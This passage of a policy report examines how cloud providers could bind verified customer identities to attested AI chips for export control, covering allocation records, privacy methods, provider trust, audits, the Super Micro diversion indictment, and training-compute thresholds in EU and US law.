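The loss of oversight may be smaller than it seems, because providers often see little of their customers' work anyway. A bare-metal tenant, for example, controls the whole server. Many lawful customers would also object to closer inspection. Tang and Tran report that their working group was more cautious about monitoring workloads than about checking locations, because monitoring requires much more detailed data about users.

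Attested software could recover some of the lost information without exposing the rest. The customer and the regulator would agree on a small reporting program and inspect its code. The verifier would add the program's measurement to its list of approved values, and the program would run inside the protected virtual machine, where it could observe the work. At the end of each month, the program would report a few facts, such as the number of chip-hours and whether the work was a recommender system, and sign them with a key that never leaves the protected environment. The verifier would use attestation to confirm that the approved program held that key, and could then accept the facts without seeing the customer's data or model. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar idea for treaties, in the form of signed certificates of work.

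The program would have to observe all the relevant work. Otherwise, a tenant could run it beside a harmless job and do the rest of the work on other chips. Classifying work is also harder than counting chip-hours. Some recommendation systems now use the same type of neural network as language models, so a tenant might be able to disguise one as the other. Some members of Tang and Tran's group thought narrow, privacy-preserving checks had a future but would be difficult to introduce in the near term.

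Even a reliable program of this kind would report on the work, not the customer. It could include the customer's name only if someone had entered it, and nothing inside the machine could confirm that the name was right.

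## How could a customer's identity be bound to an attested chip?

A provider can link a customer's already verified name to particular chips in a way that is hard to alter. This requires a credential for the customer, attestation and location results for the chips, and a signed record that lists both.

No cloud provider appears to have deployed all of this together. Even Avellar and Grunewald, who cover locations, users and uses in one paper, propose a separate check for each. The procedure below therefore combines technical parts, most of which already exist. The order of the steps, the format of the record and the requirement that all the results agree are suggestions for joining them.

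### The procedure, step by step

Suppose an invented Singapore company, Alder, wants to rent 512 H100s from a provider in Osaka.

1. The provider, or a firm it hires, does a KYC check on Alder. Alder generates a key pair and signs a random number to show that it holds the private key. The checker then issues a credential, which is a signed statement of Alder's registration number, its ultimate parent, the date of the check and Alder's public key. The credential might expire after 90 days, since ownership can change.
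2. Alder signs a rental request that states the number of chips, the data center and the dates. It should keep its private key in a device that signs messages without revealing the key, so that no employee can copy it.
3. The provider chooses 64 servers of eight chips each and drafts an allocation record. The GPUs attest to the verifier, using a nonce that depends on the draft. The servers have to run in confidential-computing mode, because Nvidia's monitoring service doesn't attest H100s outside it.
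4. Landmark servers time the chips' signed answers and check that the chips are close enough to Osaka.
5. The provider and Alder sign the finished record, and the provider sends it to a register.
6. A key service checks that Alder's credential is still valid, that both signatures match, and that the attestation and location results refer to the chips in the record. Only then does it release the login or decryption keys that Alder needs.
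7. The verifier and the landmark servers repeat their checks during the rental, with a new nonce each time. The key service renews Alder's access only if the chips pass.
8. At the end, the provider signs a closing entry, cancels Alder's login and wipes the servers. The chips' own certificates stay valid, because the next tenant will need them.

Repeating the checks is practical. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that re-attests each rented machine about 20 times a day. At that rate, Alder's chips would require 1,280 requests a day to a service like Intel's, which accepts eight GPUs per request. A more basic limit is that revocation ends Alder's access to the chips but not to any model it has already copied elsewhere.

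### Tying the record to the chips

A nonce normally shows only that an answer is new, but in this procedure it would also tie the chips' signatures to the record. The verifier would send a random number, and the provider's software would compute one digest from that number and the draft record. The chips would then sign this digest as their nonce. SHA-256, a common type of digest, is 32 bytes long, the same length as the nonce that Nvidia's GPUs sign. If the provider later replaced Alder's account number with someone else's, the digest of the altered record would no longer match the signed nonce.

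Some cloud software already links two proofs like this. According to Phala's *Attestation Integration*, the company's software on Google Cloud gets a signed report from the CPU. It then includes a digest of that report when it requests a second report from a virtual security chip, so a verifier can tell that the two belong together.

However, a GPU will sign any nonce it receives. A dishonest provider could attest 512 chips for Alder's record and then connect Alder to a different 512. To prevent this, approved software inside Alder's own protected virtual machine should collect the GPUs' reports. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* places the GPU's report inside the CPU's signed report, so one signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, also puts the GPU's evidence into each server's combined report.

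The finished record would need roughly the following fields.

| Field | Contents | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Pseudonymous account number and a digest of the customer's credential | Provider and KYC checker |
| Parent code | A code shared by all companies with the same ultimate parent | KYC checker |
| Site | Provider, data center, and any data centers linked to it | Provider |
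| Chips | Each GPU's device number, its server, and the share rented if several customers use it | Manufacturer for the numbers, provider for the rest |
| Capacity | Total TPP | Anyone can calculate it |
| Period | Start and end times | Provider and customer |
| Nonces | The verifier's random numbers and the digests the GPUs signed | Verifier |
| Results | Digests of the attestation and location results, with times | Verifier and landmark operator |
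| Resale | Whether the customer may pass capacity on, and the numbers of any resulting records | Provider and customer |
| Status | Earlier record replaced, if any, and closing time | Provider |
| Signatures | One from the provider and one from the customer | Each signer |

The register should reject a record if another one lists the same whole GPU for an overlapping period. It also needs a list of all existing chips, or a provider could leave some out. Scher and Thiergart describe such a list, in which owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. They think a government could set it up in under a year.

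*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft format published by Intel, defines a similar but simpler record, which is a signed statement that an Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The statement identifies the machine by a number that also appears in its attestation reports, and it names the owner by a web domain or another globally unique identifier, such as the codes that banks use for companies. The statement must include a start and an end date. The signer does not have to be the owner, so a cloud company or a contractor could sign for someone else.

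An allocation record would have to name the tenant instead of the owner and list GPUs as well as the machine. It would also have to expire much sooner. Intel's software makes each statement valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to cancel a single statement early. That may suit a server that stays with one cloud company for years, but if a provider rents by the hour, its statements would be false for almost all of those five years. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the validity period short.

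### Three strengths of binding

Providers already have the weakest form of binding, a database entry that assigns certain servers to an account. The provider can change the entry before an audit, and an employee might do so without the provider's knowledge. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors compare allocation logs with billing records and usage data. This would catch a careless change, but not consistent changes to all three.

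If the customer also signs the record, the provider can't later substitute a different account, and the customer can't deny having rented the chips. But the two could still agree on a false record from the start, or Alder could sign truthfully and then lend its login to a company in Shenzhen. A customer that doesn't run attestation also can't tell which chips it is using, so the provider could list the wrong ones.

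The strongest form of binding withholds a secret the customer needs, such as the key to the virtual machine's disk, until a key service has verified both the machine and the customer. Software inside the protected virtual machine generates a key pair and puts a digest of the public key into the machine's attestation report. Alder authenticates to the key service with its own private key. If the report matches the record, the key service encrypts the secret with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it, so the provider can't secretly move Alder's disk to an unrecorded server.

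Phala runs a key service that works much like this, though it checks machines and software rather than customers' ownership. It releases keys only to software whose measurements someone registered beforehand. The key service in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* also records the network address from which a virtual machine first passed attestation. If that address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the hardware's owner has to request a new one. This makes copying the disk to another site harder, but it would be harsh on a data center that was only changing its internet provider.

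These systems protect a customer's secrets from the people who run the hardware. A regulator also wants to constrain the customer, which is harder, because Alder has its own copy of its data and can send that data anywhere. The key service must therefore control something Alder doesn't have, such as the login to the servers, and the provider must refuse to start the servers any other way. If the provider and Alder cooperate, they can ignore the key service and use 512 other chips in ordinary mode without making a record.

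| Binding | What the provider could hide alone | What the customer could hide alone | What they could hide together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's database entry | Altered or invented entries | Its owner, and who uses its login | Almost anything |
| Record signed by both | Which chips it really supplied | Its owner, and who uses its login | A false record agreed in advance |
| Keys released to an attested machine | Rentals to others that it never records | Its owner, and resale from inside the machine | Chips they use without a record |

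The customer's column hardly changes from one row to the next because better cryptography makes it harder to swap machines and edit records but doesn't improve the KYC check. Whether the strongest form is worth its cost depends partly on how likely providers are to lie.

### Which parts exist

Cloud companies' login systems can already accept attestation results. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) explains that Google issues these results as OpenID Connect tokens, the format behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. A protected program on Google's cloud can present its token to Amazon's access system and, if the Amazon customer has approved this, retrieve data or keys stored with Amazon. A key service for rented GPUs could use the same kind of token, extended to cover the GPUs and the allocation record.

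The party that accepts a token has to check the right parts of it. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed Google's system, warned that customers could make a mistake in their settings on the Amazon side. If a customer forgot to require one entry in the token, a program running on a debugging version of Google's software could also gain access with an accurate token. A key service for export control would have many more entries to check, including the device numbers, the period, the location and the credential's expiry date.

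Workload-identity standards name programs. SPIFFE, an open standard that many companies use inside their networks, gives each running program a short-lived certificate that identifies it to other programs. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has a working group, WIMSE, on using such identities across systems. These identities could show which of Alder's programs requested a key. But the organization that runs the programs chooses their names, so the certificate doesn't reveal who owns the organization. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which covers identities for AI agents, adds that a credential identifies whoever presents it, but attestation is needed to show whether the underlying machine is sound.

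Researchers have also tied protected machines to known data centers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an operator runs a protected virtual machine on its own premises and forwards some of the verifier's questions to an honest server in a reputable data center. Each answer would be genuine, but the answers would come from two different machines and together would falsely suggest that the customer's work was running in the reputable data center.

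Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that has its own certificate from the cloud provider. The TPM signs measurements of the software that started the server. The protected virtual machine includes a digest of the TPM-backed key in its own report, which the CPU signs. A verifier accepts the result only if the TPM and CPU reports match, and the key stops working if the operator changes the underlying software. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors, but it did not include GPUs. They assume that the cloud provider will not tamper with the hardware, but researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000.

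Google offers a simpler check for its own machines. An Intel processor's attestation evidence contains a number that identifies the host, and anyone can look that number up in a public Google register. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the lookup to its software so that users can tell whether a service is running in a Google data center. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to check the rented virtual machine as well as the host. A group of companies called the Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a register that isn't specific to one provider. Each entry links a machine's hardware number to a verified facility, and several members check and sign it, according to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance.

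In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) compare Data Center Execution Assurance with Intel's ownership statements and find that both depend on a snapshot of the provider's inventory. If an operator removed a machine from the data center, the machine would still pass verification until its statement expired or the provider updated its list. Repeated delay-based checks would help, at least if the machine had moved to another country.

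All these schemes link a machine to a provider or a building. There seems to be no public example that also links every GPU in a large rental to the tenant and its ultimate parent company.

### Two customers with one parent

Suppose that Alder starts renting its 512 H100s in January, and that in March another invented company, Birch, rents 512 more in the same data center. Each account has 512 × 15,832 = 8,105,984 TPP, below the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000, but together they have 16.2 million. Alder is registered in Singapore and Birch in Malaysia, and they have different directors. The same Shenzhen company owns both through holding companies, which Alder and Birch had presented as their ultimate parents.

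The first KYC checks miss this. The checker finds both holding companies in the local business registers and issues two credentials with different parent codes. Alder and Birch sign their requests with different keys, as two unrelated companies would.

Attestation then shows 1,024 genuine H100s with 1,024 different device numbers. It would have exposed a provider that counted one chip twice, but this provider hasn't. The location check correctly places the chips near Osaka. Both allocation records are accurate about the chips, the accounts and the dates. The register shows two customers with 8.1 million TPP each, so the key service has no grounds to refuse either. Repeating these checks every 72 minutes would give the same results until the rentals ended.

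In April, Alder's credential comes up for renewal. By then, a screening service has newer ownership data, and the checker discovers the Shenzhen company behind Alder's holding company. It issues a new credential with the Shenzhen company's parent code. Birch's credential expires in late May, and after the same search the checker gives Birch the same code. The register can now add the two records and flag a total of 16.2 million TPP.

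The ownership search reveals the connection, which no check on the chips could have done. The allocation records show that the combined total passed the threshold in March, when Birch's rental began, and identify the 1,024 chips involved. They also show what the provider had on file at each date, which could help an honest provider prove that it didn't know, or expose one that ignored a warning.

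Whether the common parent changes the provider's legal position depends on how BIS counts, which is still unsettled. If BIS counts each corporate group separately, the common parent determines whether the provider is over the threshold. If it adds up all customers with Chinese parents, as Morrison Foerster seems to expect, the provider would be over the threshold even if Alder and Birch were unrelated.

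The provider might become suspicious before April. If Alder and Birch were training one model together, the provider's network equipment would register heavy traffic between the GPUs of two supposedly unrelated accounts, even if the data were encrypted. The same person might also pay both bills. Neither sign would prove common ownership, since independent companies can work together or share a contractor, but either would justify an earlier search.

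If Birch had rented from a different provider, neither provider would have seen these signs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A common register with parent codes could let providers share some of this information without revealing their customers' names to one another. The register would still fail if the Shenzhen company used nominee shareholders whom the screening service never connected to it.

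### Keeping customers' names private

A register of allocation records would show who rents how many chips, where and for how long. Competitors could infer a company's plans from it, and foreign intelligence services would want to steal it. Most parties in the procedure don't need customers' names, so the register's designers could withhold the names from those parties.

Pseudonymous account numbers are the simplest method. The verifier, the chip manufacturer and the landmark operators would see only a number, which the provider and the KYC checker could match to Alder. If Alder used the same number everywhere, anyone with access to the records could track its growth and perhaps guess its name from the size of its rentals. Using a different number for each provider would prevent this, but then nobody could add up Alder's rentals across providers.

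The parent code solves part of the problem. The checker would calculate it from the parent's registration number and a secret key, so that Alder and Birch received the same code without the parent's name being revealed to the register. Registration numbers are public, so without the key anyone could calculate the codes of all likely parents and look for a match. All the checkers would have to use the same key or a central service that held it, and whoever held the key could identify any parent in the register.

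Chip numbers can also reveal who a customer is. Bronk and colleagues warn that the identifying number in an Intel machine's attestation evidence can let others track the machine from one check to the next. The operator can change that number by doing a factory reset, but an Nvidia GPU's device key never changes. When copies of the records leave the register, they could contain a digest of each device number mixed with a random value, instead of the number itself.

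A group signature lets any member of a group sign in the group's name. If the group consisted of all verified customers, Alder's signature would show that a verified customer had signed the record, and only a designated "opener" could find out which one. This could hide Alder's identity from the verifier and the register, but the provider would still need to know it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership of their customers.

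Ordinary group signatures also prevent the register from linking two signatures by the same customer. A company could then split a large rental into several small ones, and nobody would add them up unless the records contained a parent code or something similar.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide even more, because they let a customer prove that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Alder, for example, could prove that its credential names a parent outside the listed countries without revealing the parent. Rezabek and colleagues propose a similar proof for machines. The certificate for a cloud server's virtual TPM often discloses its region, so the virtual machine would prove only that the certificate came from an approved provider. They expect the main difficulty to be persuading cloud companies to publish the lists that the proof requires. A simpler alternative is to compare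 the reports inside the protected virtual machine and release only a pass or a fail.

A proof about a credential is no more accurate than the credential. In January, Alder could have produced a valid zero-knowledge proof that its parent was not in China, because its credential named the Singapore holding company. The register would have held only that proof, while the provider's files would at least have contained the holding company's name, which an investigator could have looked into.

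| Method | What it hides | From whom | Who can trace the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous account number | Customer's name | Verifier, manufacturer, landmark operators | Provider and KYC checker |
| Parent code | Parent's name, but not that two customers share it | Register and other providers | Holder of the secret key |
| Group signature | Which verified customer signed | Everyone but the opener | Opener, then KYC checker |
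| Zero-knowledge proof | The data behind a statement | Whoever checks the proof | KYC checker, if it kept its files |

Tracing a customer takes more work when the records hide more information. With parent codes, once the checkers had corrected the credentials, an official who learned about the Shenzhen company could ask for its code and find all matching records in one search. With group signatures alone, the opener might have to open every signature from the same months, including those of customers no one suspects. Cryptographers have designed "traceable" signatures that let an authority find one member's signatures without opening the rest, but someone must first identify which members belong to the Shenzhen company.

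The opener or the KYC checker may also be in a different country from the official, who would then need help from a foreign court or government. The key service could suspend Alder's and Birch's access in the meantime. That would stop a training run that might be unlawful, but if the suspicion proved wrong, two innocent customers would have lost weeks of work.

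## How far must the cloud provider be trusted?

In the rental to Alder, the provider chooses the servers, drafts and signs the allocation record, and controls the login. Proposals for regulating AI give providers this much responsibility because no other company knows as much about a rental. The provider signs the contract, collects the payment, logs which machines each customer has, and can switch them off. But its income depends on the customers it would be checking.

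### Why proposals rely on providers

Later proposals build on the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that governments often rely on AI companies to report their own work, and that these companies have growing reasons to hide some of it. It proposes making cloud providers intermediaries, as governments already do with banks and airlines. Airlines, for example, verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let some passengers board.

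A provider would protect customers' models and data from theft, record who used how much computing power, verify what customers said about themselves and their work, and cut off customers that broke the rules. Heim and colleagues describe weaker and stronger versions of this role. In a weak version, the provider keeps its records private until the law requires it to hand them over. In a strong version, it refuses to start a large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

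Companies that can house tens of thousands of AI chips are far fewer than banks, and each typically serves several AI developers. Few customers rent on that scale, so providers could exempt almost everyone else from scrutiny. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect the technical data they would need, to improve their services.

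The paper used the 2023 executive order on AI as its case study, but the idea has outlasted the order. Avellar and Grunewald use the paper's method of estimating how much computing a customer uses and add outside auditors to check the provider's figures. The November 2026 rule requires providers to look into who owns their customers and to get a license before supplying some of them, which gives providers versions of two of the four jobs.

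The scheme is weaker when the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape the rules by calling its work internal. But when Google trains a model on its own chips, it has no rental contract or customer payment to show an auditor, and nobody outside the company can countersign the record.

### What the provider can see

In any rental, the provider knows whom it billed, for which machines and for how many hours. It can also measure how much electricity its servers draw and how much data they exchange with each other and the internet. Customers can fake a name, a billing address or an internet address, but Heim and colleagues consider the machines and hours on a bill very hard or impossible to fake, because the provider measures these itself.

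What else the provider can see depends on the type of rental. A bare-metal tenant controls all the software on the server, so the provider can normally observe it only from outside. If the tenant rents a virtual machine, the provider runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, and can use it to measure how busy the hardware is. The provider could also use it to read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission, unless the law compels them or they need to keep the system working. In confidential-computing mode, the provider could not read the memory even if it broke that promise.

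| Type of rental | What the provider can observe | What it can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Bill, hours, power, network traffic | How busy the chips are, and the kind of work |
| Virtual machine | The same, and often how busy the hardware is | The kind of work, unless it inspects the customer's code or data |
| Confidential-computing mode | Bill, hours, power, network traffic, and attestation results if the customer shares them | How busy the chips are, and the kind of work |

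The provider has to infer the kind of work from patterns in how its machines are used. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little to the outside. They cite research in which software trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. However, in studies of this kind the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, and a real customer could disguise its work, though this would probably slow it down. At the same 5 percent error rate, a provider would misjudge about 50 of 1,000 large jobs and could then report innocent customers to the government.

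### What attestation leaves to the provider's word

Even if all of a provider's listed chips pass attestation and the location check, a regulator must still rely on the provider's word that the named tenant had the chips, that the list is complete, and that someone checked the tenant's identity.

An auditor can check the claim about the tenant against the customer's signature on the allocation record and the customer's bank statements. A B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, rents for about $7.19 an hour, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). At that price, renting 512 of them for 30 days would cost about $2.7 million. If Alder's bank statements showed payments of only $300,000, or if a company in Shenzhen had paid the rest, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that Alder was the real tenant.

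A provider can sign a list that leaves out some of its chips, so officials would need other ways to check that the list is complete. They could compare it with a central register of chips and with location reports. If a chip answered a landmark server but wasn't on the provider's list, the list would be incomplete. Electricity use is a rougher check. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 1,000 undeclared H100s at full load would add 700 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

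Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters file their KYC reports on a government platform. Software would compare the reports with export licenses and shipment records, and flag any customer that had passed a size threshold without a report on file. A regulator could likewise compare KYC reports on cloud tenants with allocation records. This would reveal missing identity checks. To find careless ones, an auditor would have to repeat some of the checks, using company registers and ownership data that didn't come from the provider. For suspicious cases, Heim and colleagues suggest commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners, as banks sometimes do.

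| Provider's claim | Records an auditor could compare | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The named tenant had the chips | Customer's signature and bank statements | A tenant that helps the provider lie, or lends out its login |
| The list is complete | Chip registry, location reports, electricity meter | Unregistered chips that stay offline |
| Someone checked the tenant's identity | KYC reports, company registers, a repeated search | An owner whom no register names |

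These comparisons work best with records that the provider doesn't control, such as a customer's bank statement or the power company's meter readings. The logs and bills in Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits all come from the provider.

### Reconciling 10,000 chips

Suppose a register lists 10,000 H100s at a provider's site. One day, 9,700 of them answer the landmark servers with valid signatures, and the provider's allocation records cover 9,000.

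An auditor knows from these totals that 300 chips are silent and 1,000 have no recorded tenant, but not how many chips are in both groups. The number of working chips with no recorded tenant could be anywhere from 700, if none of the silent chips has a recorded tenant, to 1,000, if all of them do. The auditor therefore needs to compare the lists of device numbers. Suppose this shows that 60 of the silent chips are in the allocation records.

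| | Answering | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tenant | 8,940 | 60 | 9,000 |
| No recorded tenant | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The 760 working chips with no recorded tenant may be idle, held in reserve for repairs, or running the provider's own work. The provider may also be renting them to a customer it left out of its records. If that customer were Chinese, the chips' combined 12.03 million TPP would put the provider just over the November rule's threshold.

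The auditor would first ask for power readings from those racks. Idle chips draw much less than busy ones, and 760 H100s at full load would draw about 530 kilowatts. If the readings were high, the auditor would ask who ran the work and compare the provider's income with what its recorded rentals should have earned.

The 240 silent chips without a tenant may be broken, waiting for installation, or in another country. Ordinary faults would explain only some of them, because a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at the 0.45 percent annual rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. A recent delivery could explain the rest, so the auditor would ask for delivery dates, repair records and receipts for returned chips, and then for access to the chips themselves. The 240 chips would fill 30 servers, few enough for an inspector to power on every one.

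The 60 silent chips that do have a tenant may have failed, or a tenant's firewall may be blocking the landmark servers' messages to them. The auditor could ask the tenants, who would probably have complained or demanded a refund if their chips had stopped working. If a tenant had never heard of the chips, that would mean the provider had invented the rental, perhaps to account for chips it no longer had.

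The auditor should also confirm a random sample of the 8,940 rentals with the tenants, since a false name in an allocation record doesn't affect any of these totals. All the counts must refer to the same time, or short rentals will create false gaps between them.

Unregistered chips would not appear in this comparison. If the provider had bought another 1,000 used H100s and kept them offline, all the numbers in the table would be the same. The auditor could discover them only through the electricity bill, a tip or a physical inspection of the building.

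### The Super Micro indictment

Site visits also have a weakness, because the people under inspection control the building. A Super Micro co-founder who sat on the company's board, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker allegedly took advantage of this, according to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. The account below relies on the summary of the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty in court.

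Prosecutors allege that the three men sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly used false documents to pose as the end user, then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

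To deceive Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro audited one warehouse in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate preparing the dummies, and the two used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

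Supermicro says it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company is cooperating with the investigation and considers the alleged conduct a breach of its policies.

If the inspectors had used attestation, they could have picked servers at random, powered them on and sent each GPU a nonce, which a non-working replica could not have signed. If every server had been a dummy, the first test would have exposed the scheme. If half had been dummies, five tests would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would also have needed a list of device numbers for the hardware Super Micro had sold to the company, because otherwise the defendants could have borrowed a few genuine servers for the day.

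An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which a warehouse may not be able to supply, so the inspectors might have to take their sample to a data center for the test. They should also disconnect each server from outside networks, because a dummy with a hidden connection could forward the nonce to a real GPU in China. The inspectors could save the signed report to a laptop and check it against Nvidia's certificates later.

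Even a successful test would have covered only one day, and the owner could have shipped genuine servers to China the next morning. Officials would still need regular location checks after installation. They would also need to set a deadline for installing the servers, because without one an owner could keep claiming they were in storage.

### G42's framework and Nvidia's customer lists

G42, a large provider and AI group in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2026 that it intended to build similar checks into its own data centers through an "assurance framework" for its American chips. The company was trying to reassure officials in Washington, who have long worried that China could obtain American technology through the Gulf states, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

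The framework is supposed to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. It should also show continuously how G42 has deployed them and for what authorized use. G42 also plans to track the use of its clusters cryptographically. The chips will run in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which has access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation between systems. G42 says it developed this environment under the guidance of the US and UAE governments.

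G42 describes the environment as already existing, but the location checks and usage tracking were still plans in February. Avellar and Grunewald described the framework as under development in September. The announcement doesn't explain how G42 would tie a chip to a named tenant or who outside the company would check the results. If G42 ran the whole system itself, a regulator would still be relying on the company's word, though false entries might be harder to make.

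Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal summarizes. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

Nvidia had already put limits on neoclouds' customers. Early in November, it told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). It gave the instruction orally, through sales staff and regional offices, and issued no official document, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Two unnamed people told CNBC that after the BIS rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of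 the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | In place, by G42's own description |
| G42's location checks and usage tracking | Announced, and under development in September |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Running on more than 100,000 GPUs; mandatory use by non-US neoclouds announced without a start date |
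| Nvidia's demand for customer lists | Reportedly in force, but not confirmed by Nvidia |
| Some sellers' ban on Chinese tenants | Reportedly in force, according to unnamed sources |

A customer list could help an auditor, because the provider would have named its customers before it received the chips. If the allocation records later showed different customers, the auditor could ask what had changed. However, the list still comes from the provider, and it may name an intermediary such as NauNau instead of the company that uses the chips. The reports don't mention Nvidia matching customers to device numbers or giving the lists to BIS.

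### Reasons to tell the truth, and to lie

An honest provider may lose a lot of money by turning away a Chinese tenant. At $7.19 an hour each, 1,000 B300s would earn about $63 million a year if customers rented them all the time. The provider would have to find another tenant, and the rental price of a B300 has fallen by about 7 percent in a month. Foreign cloud providers feared that Nvidia's 51 percent requirement would "definitely hurt business", according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). The loss would be worst for a provider that depends on one Chinese customer, as Nscale did in 2025.

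Honest disclosure can also conflict with a provider's confidentiality promises to customers, like the one Datasection cites. Many contracts probably include similar terms. A legal order from a regulator would usually override them, but a request from Nvidia might not. Providers may also dislike giving Nvidia their customer lists because it finances other neoclouds, with more than $170 billion at stake in them, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

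Some providers have already resisted this kind of control. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some partners they could rent only to customers it approved. Nvidia reportedly paused some deals because partners were irritated and its own staff worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied pausing the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

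A dishonest provider risks losing its license or its chip supply, and its managers could go to prison. The men in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years for the most serious charge. For a growing neocloud, the threat to its chip supply may matter most, since it can't expand without new chips. But suppliers don't always distinguish between honest and dishonest customers. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that server builders, including Dell and Super Micro, have had to suspend all shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, which would have cut off even providers with perfect records.

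The strictest private limits may encourage lying. Suppose a provider rents 300 H100s to a Chinese startup and has no other Chinese customers. The total is 4.7 million TPP, well below the November rule's threshold, so the rental is legal without a license. But some sellers will reportedly refuse to supply the provider if it truthfully names the startup. The provider therefore has a reason to leave the startup off its list, or to accept a Singapore intermediary without asking who is behind it. BIS can be lenient with companies that voluntarily report violations, but that wouldn't help this provider, which has broken no law and mainly needs to worry about its suppliers.

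## Can signed usage records replace self-reported training compute?

An allocation record shows who had which chips and for how long. Laws on the most capable AI models depend instead on how much computation went into training a model. In the European Union and the United States, developers work out that figure themselves.

### Who calculates the number now

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer has extra safety duties and must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

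The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method if they document their assumptions and judge the result accurate to within 30 percent. That margin matters near the threshold, because a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true number was 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

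California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026, according to KPMG. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The operation count determines which developers each law covers, but none of the laws appears to require developers to file the calculation.

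The European Commission has the clearest power to check. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could ask for a cluster's logs, but they would come from the developer.

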